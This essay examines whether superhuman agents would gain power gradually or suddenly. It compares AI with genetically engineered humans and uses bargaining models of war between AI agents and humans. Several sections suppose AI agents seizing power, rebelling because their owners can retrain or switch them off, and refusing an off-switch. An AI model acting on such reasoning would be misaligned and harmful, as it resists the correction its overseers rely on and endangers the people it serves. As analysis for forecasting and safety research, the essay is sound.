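# Gradual or sudden transitions to superhuman agents, and the comparison with genetically engineered humans

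## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how agents more capable than humans would gain power if anyone built them. Some expect such agents to gain influence step by step, through jobs, markets, law and politics, slowly enough for people to notice mistakes and correct them. Others think the agents could take control within days or months, perhaps after a long period when little seemed wrong. One argument for the gradual view compares the agents to genetically engineered humans, who would rise over decades, with no single day on which "the superhumans" came into being. Critics reply that a group can rise gradually and still become able to take control in a single coordinated move.

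A superhuman agent is a person, AI system or group that pursues goals and outperforms the best humans at most of the work that confers power, such as scientific research, engineering, military and business strategy, and persuasion. The transition is the period in which superhuman agents go from having little influence to having much. Writers on AI call this period "takeoff" and use "slow", "fast", "soft" and "hard" to mean different things. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) lists about a dozen definitions. He began collecting them because, when he asked people who argued for a slow or fast takeoff for specifics, he often found he had misunderstood them.

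"Gradual" and "sudden" can refer to four questions: whether capability follows its past trend or jumps above it, how fast it grows, whether there is an identifiable date when superhuman agents first exist, and whether control passes to them gradually or in one step. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

### Whether capability follows its trend

Progress is continuous when it stays close to what past trends predict, and discontinuous when one advance moves a measure far above its past trend. The research group AI Impacts turned this into a number. A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what an extrapolation would give. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans at most kinds of intellectual work.) The size of the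 discontinuity is a number of years of earlier progress. The formula in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the time that actually passed:

size in years = (gain since the last data point ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last data point

If a measure stands at 100 and has been rising 2 points a year, its trend value a year later is 102. If a new system then scores 122, it is 20 points above trend. At the earlier rate, those 20 points would have taken ten years, so the discontinuity is ten years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred or more "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier data formed a trend clear enough to depart from. A jump in the strength of chess programs in 2007 was a discontinuity of a little over five years, too small to count as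 substantial.

The size of a discontinuity in years doesn't measure its impact. If a measure doubles every year, a system must be about a thousand times above trend (2¹⁰ = 1,024) to count as a ten-year discontinuity. Capability can therefore multiply many times over within a few years and still count as continuous. And if a field stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected gain at once, AI Impacts records no discontinuity, though people at the time would surely call the change sudden.

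Identifying the trend also takes judgement. AI Impacts' researchers choose a straight line or an exponential, whichever seems to fit, and after two fast jumps in a row they treat the faster pace as the new trend. Barnett points out that extrapolating from eighteenth-century technology would have produced wrong predictions about the nineteenth century.

Whether a transition counts as gradual or sudden can depend on what is measured. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a classic fast-takeoff story in which AI automates AI research and its cognitive abilities improve rapidly but smoothly. Physical technology (batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft) barely improves until AI far beyond human ability produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or less. Progress would look continuous on a graph of cognitive ability but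 enormously discontinuous on a graph of physical technology.

### How fast capability grows

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined the speed of takeoff as the time it takes to get from a system of roughly human-level intelligence to one vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days.

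*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead defines takeoff by the growth of the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles begins. Even a slow takeoff in this sense involves much faster growth than we are used to. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, around six times the roughly 3 percent of recent decades, at which output takes about 23 years to double.

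Almost all economic growth in history counts as "slow" by his test. Daniel Kokotajlo checked estimates of gross world product for periods in which output doubled over some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. Even the Industrial Revolution was "slow" by this measure. Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a graph of British output, in which the Industrial Revolution looks like part of a smooth exponential curve.

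Economic output measures AI capability only indirectly, so the two can grow at different rates. AI might improve slowly for years while it remains a small part of the economy, then raise output steeply once it is nearly able to transform everything. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes this case, in which slow technical progress fails Christiano's test because its economic effect comes late. Another post, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, objects to using "slow" to mean "smooth". On a smooth path, AI at each stage helps to produce more AI, so that path may finish sooner in calendar time than one on which little happens until a late leap. Barnett classifies the economist Robin Hanson's view as "slow" because Hanson expects no single project to outrun the rest of the world, but Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could make the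 economy double on a timescale of months.

### Whether there is a moment of creation

Every AI model has a release date, but that date marks the start of only one product. AI Impacts uses scooters as an example. When a particular brand makes its first scooter, the number of that brand's scooters goes from zero to one, which is an infinitely large discontinuity by the formula, so AI Impacts sets such beginnings aside. The first scooter of any kind is a rarer event. Similarly, the release of a superhuman agent would be a real break only if nothing nearly as capable had come before it, and AI Impacts observes that new products usually replace slightly worse ones.

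Several writers doubt that anyone could give an exact date for the transition. According to Barnett, Hanson rejects the idea of AGI as an invention made at a particular moment and treats AI as an input to the economy, like electricity. Tobias Baumann expects AI to surpass humans in some fields while it lags in others, so he would avoid thresholds such as "human-level". He proposes measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises.

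A superhuman agent can first appear at a definite moment without a jump in capability. Suppose that the best human scores 90 on a very broad examination and that the best AI system gains one point a month. The system passes 90 in a particular month, but it improves no faster that month than in any other. Capability can also jump by one measure without producing a superhuman agent. For example, a system might leap decades ahead in mathematics but remain poor at strategy and persuasion.

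### Whether control passes gradually or in one step

Humans could gradually lose influence over their institutions as they hand more decisions to machines, without anyone taking power by force. This is usually called gradual disempowerment. A seizure of power is a coordinated takeover that happens over days to months, outside the existing rules.

A group's strength can grow gradually and still lead to a sudden takeover. Suppose a city keeps a home guard of 1,000 and adds 50 foreign soldiers each year. After twenty years, the foreigners match the guard in number. At some point after that, they could win a fight for the city. They then have a latent capacity to seize power, meaning that they could take control by acting together, even if they have not yet done so. If they do act, the city changes hands in a night, although their numbers grew by only the usual 50 that year. The change is sudden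 because, when the two sides are almost equally strong, a small addition decides who would win. Soldiers can meet and plan, but claiming that AI systems could do the same requires evidence.

A jump in capability can also happen without much change in who is in control. The atomic bomb is a standard example of discontinuous progress, but the United States did not take control of the world when it was the only country with the bomb, from 1945 to 1949.

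Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separated several kinds of takeoff that earlier writers tended to bundle together. Each concerns the rise of frontier AI from one level of capability to a much higher and riskier one:

- Takeoff is fast if the rise happens very rapidly.
- It is discontinuous if the rise happens much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
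- It is concentrated if one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, ends up with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- It is an intelligence explosion if AI-driven feedback makes capabilities grow explosively for at least some period. Many systems and many laboratories may take part in the feedback.
- It involves recursive self-improvement if one particular system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to improve itself again.

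Feedback loops can also die out, so the presence of one isn't enough to show that an explosion will happen. A fast takeoff can also happen without feedback, and Carlsmith's example is what Bostrom called a hardware overhang, in which plenty of computing power is already available when someone finds the software that can exploit it.

Carlsmith thinks each of these features could make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without any of them. He is concerned with misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers or users intend. Many such systems of similar strength could compete and cooperate among themselves and still leave humans without power. He notes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world.

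AI Impacts ties sudden control more closely to sudden capability. It says a large discontinuity is arguably necessary before any party can gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough strength to impose its will on everyone else. This conflicts with Carlsmith less than it seems to, because AI Impacts has in mind one party pulling away from all its rivals. That is hard to imagine if everyone's abilities rise smoothly together. Carlsmith allows for a whole class of systems overtaking humans without any member being far ahead of the others, much as the hired soldiers overtook the guard.

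The link is open to dispute even for a single party. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, lists a scenario from Kokotajlo in which AI development has no discontinuity but one project still gains a decisive advantage. A project might gain that advantage by investing far more than its rivals, or by turning a small lead into a large one. The table lists Christiano as expecting neither a discontinuity nor a decisive advantage, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting both.

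### How the debate developed

The early debate concerned a single machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky built on this argument and predicted that one AI system, probably by improving itself, would quickly outgrow the world's ability to control it. In 2008 he debated the point at length with Hanson, who held that no one project would get so far ahead of the others. Bostrom's book then added timescales to the discussion. He thought a takeoff over decades would let governments react and developers test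 slightly stronger systems one after another, while a takeoff over hours or days would make the behaviour of a single project decisive.

Christiano's 2018 essay shifted attention to the years before the most powerful systems exist. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, so the last step would be smaller than Yudkowsky supposed. Yudkowsky disagreed, and the two were still arguing when Alexander wrote about them. Much of the dispute since then has been about change that is continuous but still very fast. Even in the "slow" view that Cotra describes, the world becomes unrecognizable within years of science being automated. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI have also come to expect AGI soon, and differ from her mainly in thinking that it will transform the physical world slowly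 or hardly at all. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND treat the speed of capability gain and the speed of society's response as separate points of disagreement in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They attribute some of the dispute to different definitions of AGI, but find that substantial disagreement remains among people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data.

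## Engineered humans who gain influence over generations

Engineered humans are hypothetical people whose genes have been selected or edited to make them much more intelligent than others. They are an example of superhuman agents who could come to run much of the world without seizing it. Writers usually mention them only in passing, so the gradual scenario is a reconstruction from scattered remarks rather than one author's argument.

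### From the clinic to parliament

The scenario begins with in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which a clinic produces embryos outside the body and transfers one to the womb. In embryo selection, a laboratory reads the DNA of several embryos from the same parents and predicts each one's intelligence by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. In editing, the laboratory changes an embryo's DNA. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, explains that heritable editing works only as part of IVF, because the change has to reach a very early embryo for every cell to carry it, and no one can safely access an embryo conceived naturally. Each engineered person therefore requires a separate medical procedure.

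Few parents would choose genetic enhancement at first. In the discussion under *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a speculative forum post about gene editing, one participant gave several reasons to expect the effects to spread over several decades, on top of the time children need to grow up. IVF accounts for only a few percent of births even in rich countries, and most births are unplanned or to parents without access to it. Parents with access are cautious about new reproductive technology, and a radical enhancement would carry serious risks of side effects. Each year's newborns are also very few compared with a workforce of billions, which already includes many people of extraordinary ability.

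The engineered children go to ordinary schools. An unusually large share of them win places at selective universities and later do well in medicine, law, research and business. Employers hire them because they are good at their jobs, investors back their companies, and voters elect some of them. All of these decisions are made freely under existing rules, often without knowing that the person was engineered. After several generations, engineered people write many of the laws and run many of the large firms. Everyone else has less influence than before, although nobody has taken it from them by force.

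A peaceful transition could still go badly for the people it leaves behind. Kornienko quotes a late essay by the physicist Stephen Hawking, who expected that unimproved humans "won't be able to compete" and would presumably die out or become unimportant. She also discusses the Neanderthals, who vanished around 40,000 years ago. Researchers still debate the causes, but they have found no substantial evidence of large-scale direct violence by our species. The evidence suggests they disappeared gradually, through poor adaptation to a changing climate, competition for resources and interbreeding.

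### How much selection and editing could add

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum post by advocates of genetic enhancement, estimates that the best of 500 embryos would score about 12 points above the parents, and that 500 edits would add about 50 points. Nobody has tested these figures on a generation of adults.

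Selection has diminishing returns, for a reason that a simple formula makes clear:

expected gain = (standard deviations by which the best of *n* embryos beats the average) × (spread of predicted scores among the embryos)

With 500 embryos, the best one lies on average about three standard deviations above the mean. A gain of 12 points therefore implies that predicted scores among siblings have a standard deviation of about 4 points. With the same spread, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 6 points, and the best of five between 4 and 5. Going from five embryos to 500 would multiply the gain by only about 2.6. An ordinary round of IVF produces only a handful of embryos, so on these assumptions selection alone would add a few points. A more accurate predictor would raise the gain.

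Editing could go further, because a laboratory could introduce variants that neither parent carries, but it is less ready for use. CRISPR/Cas9, which Kornienko calls the simplest and most powerful editing method, is not yet safe or robust enough for human embryos. She thinks getting it there may take many years, partly because clinical trials of a technology for making children are hard to run. She also says that heritable editing is currently illegal worldwide.

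The scenario is much more gradual if the gains are small. An advantage of 5 IQ points would be hard to notice among the ordinary differences between children. If the first edited cohort gained 50 points, its average member would score 150, higher than all but about one in 2,300 other people, and school tests would show a break in the trend as soon as those children took them. One commenter on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* allowed for "a single great leap" but denied that a runaway process would follow, because the new people would have to grow up before they could design the next improvement. Even after such a leap in ability, their influence would grow only as their careers advanced.

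### A small minority among the most able

A modest change in a group's average has a large effect at the extremes. Suppose that 10 percent of the children born in some year are engineered, that their average IQ is 115 instead of 100, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 15. A score of 145 is two standard deviations above the average for the engineered children, and 2.275 percent of them exceed it. It is three standard deviations above the average for the other children, and 0.135 percent of them exceed it. Engineered children above 145 then make up 0.2275 percent of the whole cohort, and other children above 145 make up 0.1215 percent, so about 65 percent of everyone above 145 is engineered.

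For a cohort of one million, the same calculation at four thresholds gives:

| IQ above | Engineered people | Other people | Engineered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 50,000 | 142,800 | 26% |
| 130 | 15,900 | 20,500 | 44% |
| 145 | 2,275 | 1,215 | 65% |
| 160 | 135 | 29 | 83% |

The cohort's average IQ rises by only 1.5 points. Most engineered people would not stand out either, since 84 percent of them score below 130. If an employer compared a random engineered applicant with a random unengineered one, the unengineered applicant would score higher almost a quarter of the time.

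Influence can therefore pass to a small minority without a sudden change in any trend. Suppose that engineered children's share of births rises by one percentage point every two years. When they are 1 percent of births, they make up about 15 percent of the people above 145 in their cohort. At 5 percent of births they make up 47 percent, and at 6 percent they become the majority, with 52 percent, even though their share of births is still rising at the same rate.

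The advocates estimate that even selecting the best of 500 embryos would provide an average gain of less than 15 points. With a gain of 12 points, the engineered tenth would make up 53 percent of the people above 145, and with the 6 points gained by selecting the best of ten embryos, it would make up 28 percent. If only 3 percent of children were engineered, close to the present use of IVF in rich countries, a gain of 6 points would make them about a tenth of the people above 145. Engineered people would be overrepresented in every case, but how soon this would matter depends heavily on the technology and on how many parents use it.

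The calculation is most relevant to work that selects strongly for intellectual ability, such as mathematical research. Success in politics and business also depends on ambition, charm, family money and luck, and political parties don't limit their candidates to people with IQs above 145. Engineered people might therefore hold a much smaller share of public offices than of research prizes. Intelligence would have to help substantially in politics and business for them to end up in charge.

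### Decades between birth and high office

A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced person born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. High office takes longer to reach. A US president must be at least 35, so a child born in 2030 could not hold the post before 2065, and most presidents have been well past the minimum age. The people who hire and promote the first engineered cohorts would be older and almost all unengineered.

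Even if clinics adopted genetic engineering suddenly, the workforce would change slowly. Suppose that the engineered share of births rises from zero to 10 percent in a single year and stays there, with the same 15-point IQ advantage as before. Suppose also that everyone works from 25 to 65 and that all cohorts are the same size. No engineered person would work for the first 25 years. After 35 years, engineered people would make up 2.5 percent of the workforce and about 30 percent of workers with an IQ above 145. Those shares would rise to 5 and 47 percent after 45 years, and to 10 and 65 percent after 65 years, when the last workers born before the change have retired.

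*Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* suggested that gene editing is about as close as an organism can get to rewriting its own source code, and that humans might begin an exponential rise in intelligence before anyone builds an AI capable of one. A participant replied that each round would take at least 12 years, too slow to count as a fast takeoff. Another pointed out that the interval that matters runs from a person's birth until that person can think better than the previous generation. Profound changes to the genome might shorten this interval, or lengthen it if greater intelligence requires a longer childhood.

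Iterated embryo selection would remove some of the waiting by breeding many generations in the laboratory within a short time, with many rounds of selection before any child is born. The first children could then differ from their parents in ability far more than ordinary selection would allow. They would still need to grow up, go to school and find jobs, so the method would not do much to shorten the time they take to gain power.

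Several participants in the same discussion thought engineered humans would find it easier to work out how intelligence functions and write it in code than to keep improving their children's genes. If engineered humans switched to building AI, their slow rise could end with an AI that overtook them.

### No date of creation

The first engineered birth would have a date, but a newborn can't outperform anyone at research or persuasion. The first engineered person to win a major scientific prize would join a list of winners with ordinary genes. Statisticians might later work out the year when engineered people came to hold half of the most powerful posts, but no special event would have marked that year, and the result would depend on which posts they counted.

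There would be no clear biological boundary either. Kornienko argues that engineered people are very unlikely to become a separate species. She sets a lenient threshold for a new species of 6 million differences in base pairs (the paired chemical letters of DNA). Any two people already differ at about 3 million base pairs, and a human and a Neanderthal would differ at about three times as many. If each of the 500 edits in the advocates' estimate changed a single letter, together they would equal about one six-thousandth of the ordinary difference between two people.

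A new species would also need reproductive isolation, meaning its members have children only with one another. Kornienko thinks only strict control over reproduction could achieve this. If engineered people choose their own partners, many will have children with people who aren't engineered. Those children will inherit some of the edited or selected variants, and after a few generations it will be hard to say who belongs to which group.

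Ordinary law would govern the whole process. An engineered child would have the same rights as any other child and grow up under the same courts, taxes and criminal code. Unengineered parents and teachers would bring up the first generation. If voters disliked the results, governments could restrict the clinics or pay for wider access so that the advantage was not limited to a few families. Engineered people would be a small minority of the electorate for decades and could not block such laws by their votes alone. A government could stop further engineering, but people who were already engineered would keep their rights, jobs and genes.

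### Engineered psychopaths and the "one-shot" dispute

The peaceful version assumes that engineered people would have roughly the same motives as everyone else. One participant in the discussion under *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* first called their ethics "basically not a problem", then said only that they would be not much more of a problem than our own children already are. The participant noted that very intelligent people such as Albert Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann seem to have had fairly normal values. Others answered that Einstein and von Neumann were nowhere near superintelligent, and that no genetic change is likely to raise intelligence without affecting other traits. Two men at the top of the natural range are weak evidence about people far beyond it, though they count against the idea that high intelligence by itself makes people cruel.

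*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends making some people more intelligent so that they can work on AI safety. It describes problems of trust as tractable if these people are visibly altruistic to begin with, become smarter slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. But it also says that worrying about a power grab is "entirely reasonable".

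Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published on 4 May 2026, argues that humanity gets only one shot (often called a "critical try") at artificial superintelligence (ASI), because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett asked whether there was any extinction threat that people who agreed with it would not call "one-shot". One of his examples was a group of genetically engineered humans, much smarter than the rest of us and accidentally created as psychopaths, who could conceivably coordinate a genocide.

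Barnett asked what the word "one-shot" added, without claiming that engineered humans would be harmless. If it meant only that extinction is irreversible, it would apply to practically every extinction threat and give no extra information. If it meant that the danger was sudden, unique, extremely difficult or adversarial, he wanted people who used the word to say which. Engineered humans are hard to classify this way because their rise would probably take decades, with many chances to notice that something was wrong, yet a genocide at the end would be irreversible.

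The main reply was evidently Yudkowsky's, since another participant later addressed its writer as the essay's author. He thought engineered humans belonged to a class of problems "significantly easier than AI problems". If people handled them badly enough, though, the result could be as final for all humanity as a lost war is for a country. He added that large-scale genetic engineering is also final in this way when its results "dissolve irretrievably into the general gene pool". Marriage between engineered and other people would make a separate ruling caste less likely, but it would also spread a harmful genetic change to families who never chose it.

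Other participants mostly agreed that the case was somewhere in between. One defined a critical try as an attempt that is likely to prevent further attempts, and thought that creating a new type of human who might kill you would qualify. This participant also thought a middling outcome was more likely than with superintelligent AI. Another called the example "somewhat one-shot" but less so than AI, and said they were more concerned than most of that community about engineering for extreme intelligence.

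A further reply described how a mistake could become permanent without violence. A large engineered generation might turn out more intelligent but also unusually docile, aggressive or sociopathic. Its members would probably want future people to resemble them. Their intelligence would give them disproportionate influence over society, through voting and positions of leadership, and they would also help set the aims of the engineering programmes. Each generation could then pass the mistake to the next, with little chance for anyone to correct it. The participant thought that engineering a single person would probably not carry this risk.

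This mechanism works through the same lawful steps as the peaceful scenario and takes just as long. No engineered person could vote for the first 18 years or so, which would give parents and teachers time to notice a trait that appeared in childhood. A tendency that emerged only in adults with power would be harder to catch. If engineered people remained a tenth of each cohort, they could not outvote everyone else, so they would steer the next generation mainly by leading institutions and running the clinics.

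## The case that AI would gain power through markets, law and politics

The case that AI agents would gain influence gradually and lawfully, as genetically engineered people might, is mostly economic. Its supporters expect developers to sell many weaker agents before anyone can build a superhuman one, and they expect businesses and governments to adopt agents slowly. They also think agents would gain more from trade than from violence.

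### Weaker versions come first

Christiano's point that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build also applies to raising money. If a laboratory could raise $10 billion to train a system capable of taking over the world, he thinks it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise $5 billion six months earlier and train a system that could merely transform the world, because that developer would have made enormous profits in the meantime. He similarly argues that a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage, then used it to take the later project's resources. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated these claims on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

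If developers behave this way, each new system enters a world that has already adapted to a slightly weaker one. By the time an AI agent outperforms every human lawyer, firms on both sides of most lawsuits already use agents that are nearly as good, and judges and insurers know roughly what mistakes those agents make. The new agent's advantage over last year's agents is much smaller than its advantage over an unaided human.

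Gradual change of this kind could still be quick. Christiano expected AI's output in each field to match human output and then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double in impact. Once AI had doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, he thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He also thought heavy investment made a sudden leap less likely, because it is easier to leap ahead in a field where nobody has spent much money, and he expected developers to have spent trillions of dollars on research by the time the most powerful systems arrived.

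AI Impacts describes a similar pattern in older technologies, whose first versions almost always have very little practical value but which then improve quickly, though it had not rigorously checked how widely the pattern holds. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* explains that nuclear fuels have a hugely higher energy density than chemical fuels, and that the physics of chain reactions makes it hard to build a bomb that is only somewhat worse. Christiano's argument therefore depends on there being weaker versions of powerful AI that are worth buying.

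Yudkowsky doubts that superhuman AI will be preceded by systems with nearly as much effect, because a precursor can contain most of the ideas behind a technology and have hardly any of its effect. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. The example is weaker evidence about industries than about companies, since many firms made money from online shopping while Amazon was growing. Yudkowsky accepted that whole industries sometimes earn money before a final breakthrough, but he didn't think this would prevent a catastrophe at the end.

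He also argued that regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy. A system able to drive cars or build houses would still need permission to do so. Economic output could then stay on trend until a much more powerful system bypassed the rules. Christiano partly agreed. If people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing, he thought a sudden takeoff very likely. The world can adapt to weaker versions only if people use them.

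### Institutions take time to adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of organizations changing how they work. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and saw large gains only decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity.

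They also distinguish what a system can do from how much power it has. An agent would have to prove reliable in low-stakes work before anyone trusted it with something important, and a company that deployed unreliable agents would risk losing customers and attracting regulators. Humans would keep control by monitoring the agents and limiting their access to other systems, and more and more jobs would consist of such supervision.

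Later in 2025, they explained in a guide to the essay that "normal" did not mean unimportant. They then wrote a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both groups agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They therefore disagree partly about when such systems will arrive.

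Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists disruptions ranging from the invention of writing to nuclear weapons and the internet, and observes that new norms and institutions eventually absorbed all of them. He suggests that AI is continuing this pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and probably isn't if change overwhelms them within months. The inventions on his list were tools that people operated, so they are limited evidence about agents with goals of their own.

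Slow adoption supports the gradual view because an agent controls little if no bank, hospital or army has given it access. But slow adoption also undermines that view, because Christiano's argument requires the economy to have adapted to each system before the next one arrives. If capability doubled every year and institutions took five years to adapt, they would always be ready for systems about one thirty-second as capable as the newest. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the newest systems would have little power until institutions gave it to them. This is reassuring only if the agents could not take power without permission.

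### Why agents might prefer trade

Barnett has argued in several forum posts and discussions, including *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), that even AI agents with unusual goals would usually do better by working within the law. They could earn money and buy what they needed, as people with unusual goals do. Violence would put everything they owned at risk. An agent that the law treats as property has much less to lose, because its owner can retrain it or switch it off at any time. Rebellion may then be its only way to pursue its goals.

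Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company working to automate labour, so he has a commercial interest in whether people see such agents as safe. His argument requires only that the agents compare the likely results of fighting and trading, not that they be kind or share human values.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use Microsoft as an example of an agent between powerless and all-powerful. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down or control it like a simple tool, but it could not easily take over the world either. They expect AI agents to pass through the same range. Microsoft gets most of its influence by selling software, hiring lawyers and lobbying politicians. It is made up of people who need food, hospitals and a functioning society, and an AI agent might not need any of these.

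### A settlement that beats fighting

The political scientist James Fearon made the general argument precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division of those things should usually leave both sides better off than war would. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein, applies this bargaining model to AI agents and humans. Goldstein wrote in the forum version that a comment thread between Barnett and another user, Wei Dai, partly inspired the paper.

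Suppose the stake is worth 100, AI agents would win a conflict with probability 0.3, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The agents can expect 30 − 10 = 20 from fighting, and humans can expect 70 − 10 = 60. Both sides would therefore do better than fighting under any settlement that gives the agents between 20 and 40 and humans the rest. The range is 20 wide because settling avoids a combined loss of 20.

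Goldstein measures the losses from war as a fraction of the stake. If war destroyed 20 percent of it and the odds of winning were the same, the agents would expect 24 and humans 56, so a settlement could give the agents anything from 24 to 44. The model applies only while the two sides are roughly comparable in power. Goldstein points out that humans don't bargain with ants, because stepping on an anthill does humans almost no harm. If agents became vastly stronger than humans, the losses from fighting would no longer protect us.

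Rational sides can still go to war if they disagree about who would win. In the example, humans would concede at most 40. If the agents believed their chance of winning was 0.6, they would expect 50 from fighting and refuse. No settlement is possible if the agents' estimate of their chance is more than 0.2 above the humans' estimate, because that gap is worth more than the 20 that the two sides together would lose by fighting.

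Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and humans and AI have never fought a war that either side could learn from. Each side might also bluff. Some people may think AI could only ever be a docile tool, and would put the human chance of victory at 100 percent. Better measurement of AI capabilities would help with some of these problems.

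### How a shift in power breaks the settlement

Even if everyone agrees about the present odds, humans may choose to fight because they expect the agents to become stronger. Suppose the stake will be divided after the agents' chance of winning has risen from 0.3 to 0.8. The agents could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so they would leave humans at most 30. Humans can expect 60 if they fight now, so they prefer to fight. The agents would be willing to promise to accept less later in return for peace, but nobody could make them keep that promise once they were stronger.

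Humans prefer to fight now, even if they expect the best possible terms later, when:

(agents' later chance − agents' present chance) × stake > combined costs of fighting

A rise from 0.3 to 0.8 moves 50, far more than the combined costs of 20. A rise to 0.4 moves only 10.

| Agents' later chance | Shift in the stake | Most humans could get later | What humans expect from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
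| 0.4 | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 60 |

A small shift makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the agents' chance of winning rose to 0.4, the human share of a later settlement could be anywhere between 50 and 70. Humans who expected to do badly in the negotiations might still prefer to fight.

Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent a shift in power. The side that is growing stronger may also expect an attack and strike first. The two sides might even find it hard to compromise, because the compromise would change the balance of power between them. Agents would immediately become weaker if they accepted an off-switch, and stronger if humans gave them a right to improve themselves.

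Human governments face the same problem with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to states and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. AI could therefore cause a violent break even if the AI agents did not want to fight.

### Whether many small shifts are safe

The rise from 0.3 to 0.8 could happen in five steps of 0.1. Each step would move 10, less than the cost of fighting, so no single step would be worth a war. But if humans could see the whole path from the start, they would compare fighting now with what they would have at the end. If the stake was to be divided only once, after the last step, they could expect at most 30, the same as after a single large shift.

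Most stakes, however, produce income while power is shifting, which can make a slow shift safer than a fast one. Goldstein reports Fearon's 1996 finding that rational sides may still be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts continuously. One reason is that the weakening side can enjoy its larger share for many years before having to give it up.

Suppose the stake is a permanent income worth 100 today, and both sides value income 5 percent less for each year they must wait. If the agents' chance of winning a fight rises to 0.8 over five years, they can then expect 70 from fighting, which is worth about 54 today. That leaves humans at most 46 from a peaceful path, less than the 60 they can expect from fighting now, so they would rather fight. If the rise takes fifty years, the same 70 is worth only about 5 today, and both sides can do better by settling than by fighting in every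 year of the transition. In one such settlement, the agents receive 11 percent of the income in the first year and eventually 80 percent.

In this example, humans do better by fighting at once if the agents would reach 0.8 in less than about eleven years, even if humans could keep all the income in the meantime. If both sides discount the future by only 2 percent a year, the threshold rises to about 28 years. Many small steps are therefore safe only if the whole rise is slow enough. It could be if it takes the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the accelerating progress that Christiano describes might be too fast.

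The model treats humanity as a single decision-maker that can foresee the path and agree to fight. Real governments and companies would disagree about the danger, and many would be making money from the agents. That could stop them from starting a preventive war, but also from taking much milder action. While the agents are still weak, "fighting" might only mean switching off a data centre or passing a law, and the cost could be far below 10.

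Peace might also leave humans with little. The settlement over fifty years gives the agents most of the income without a war. If the agents' chance of victory kept rising towards certainty, they could demand nearly everything, and humans would gain nothing by refusing. This would be a form of gradual disempowerment.

### Contracts and property for AI agents

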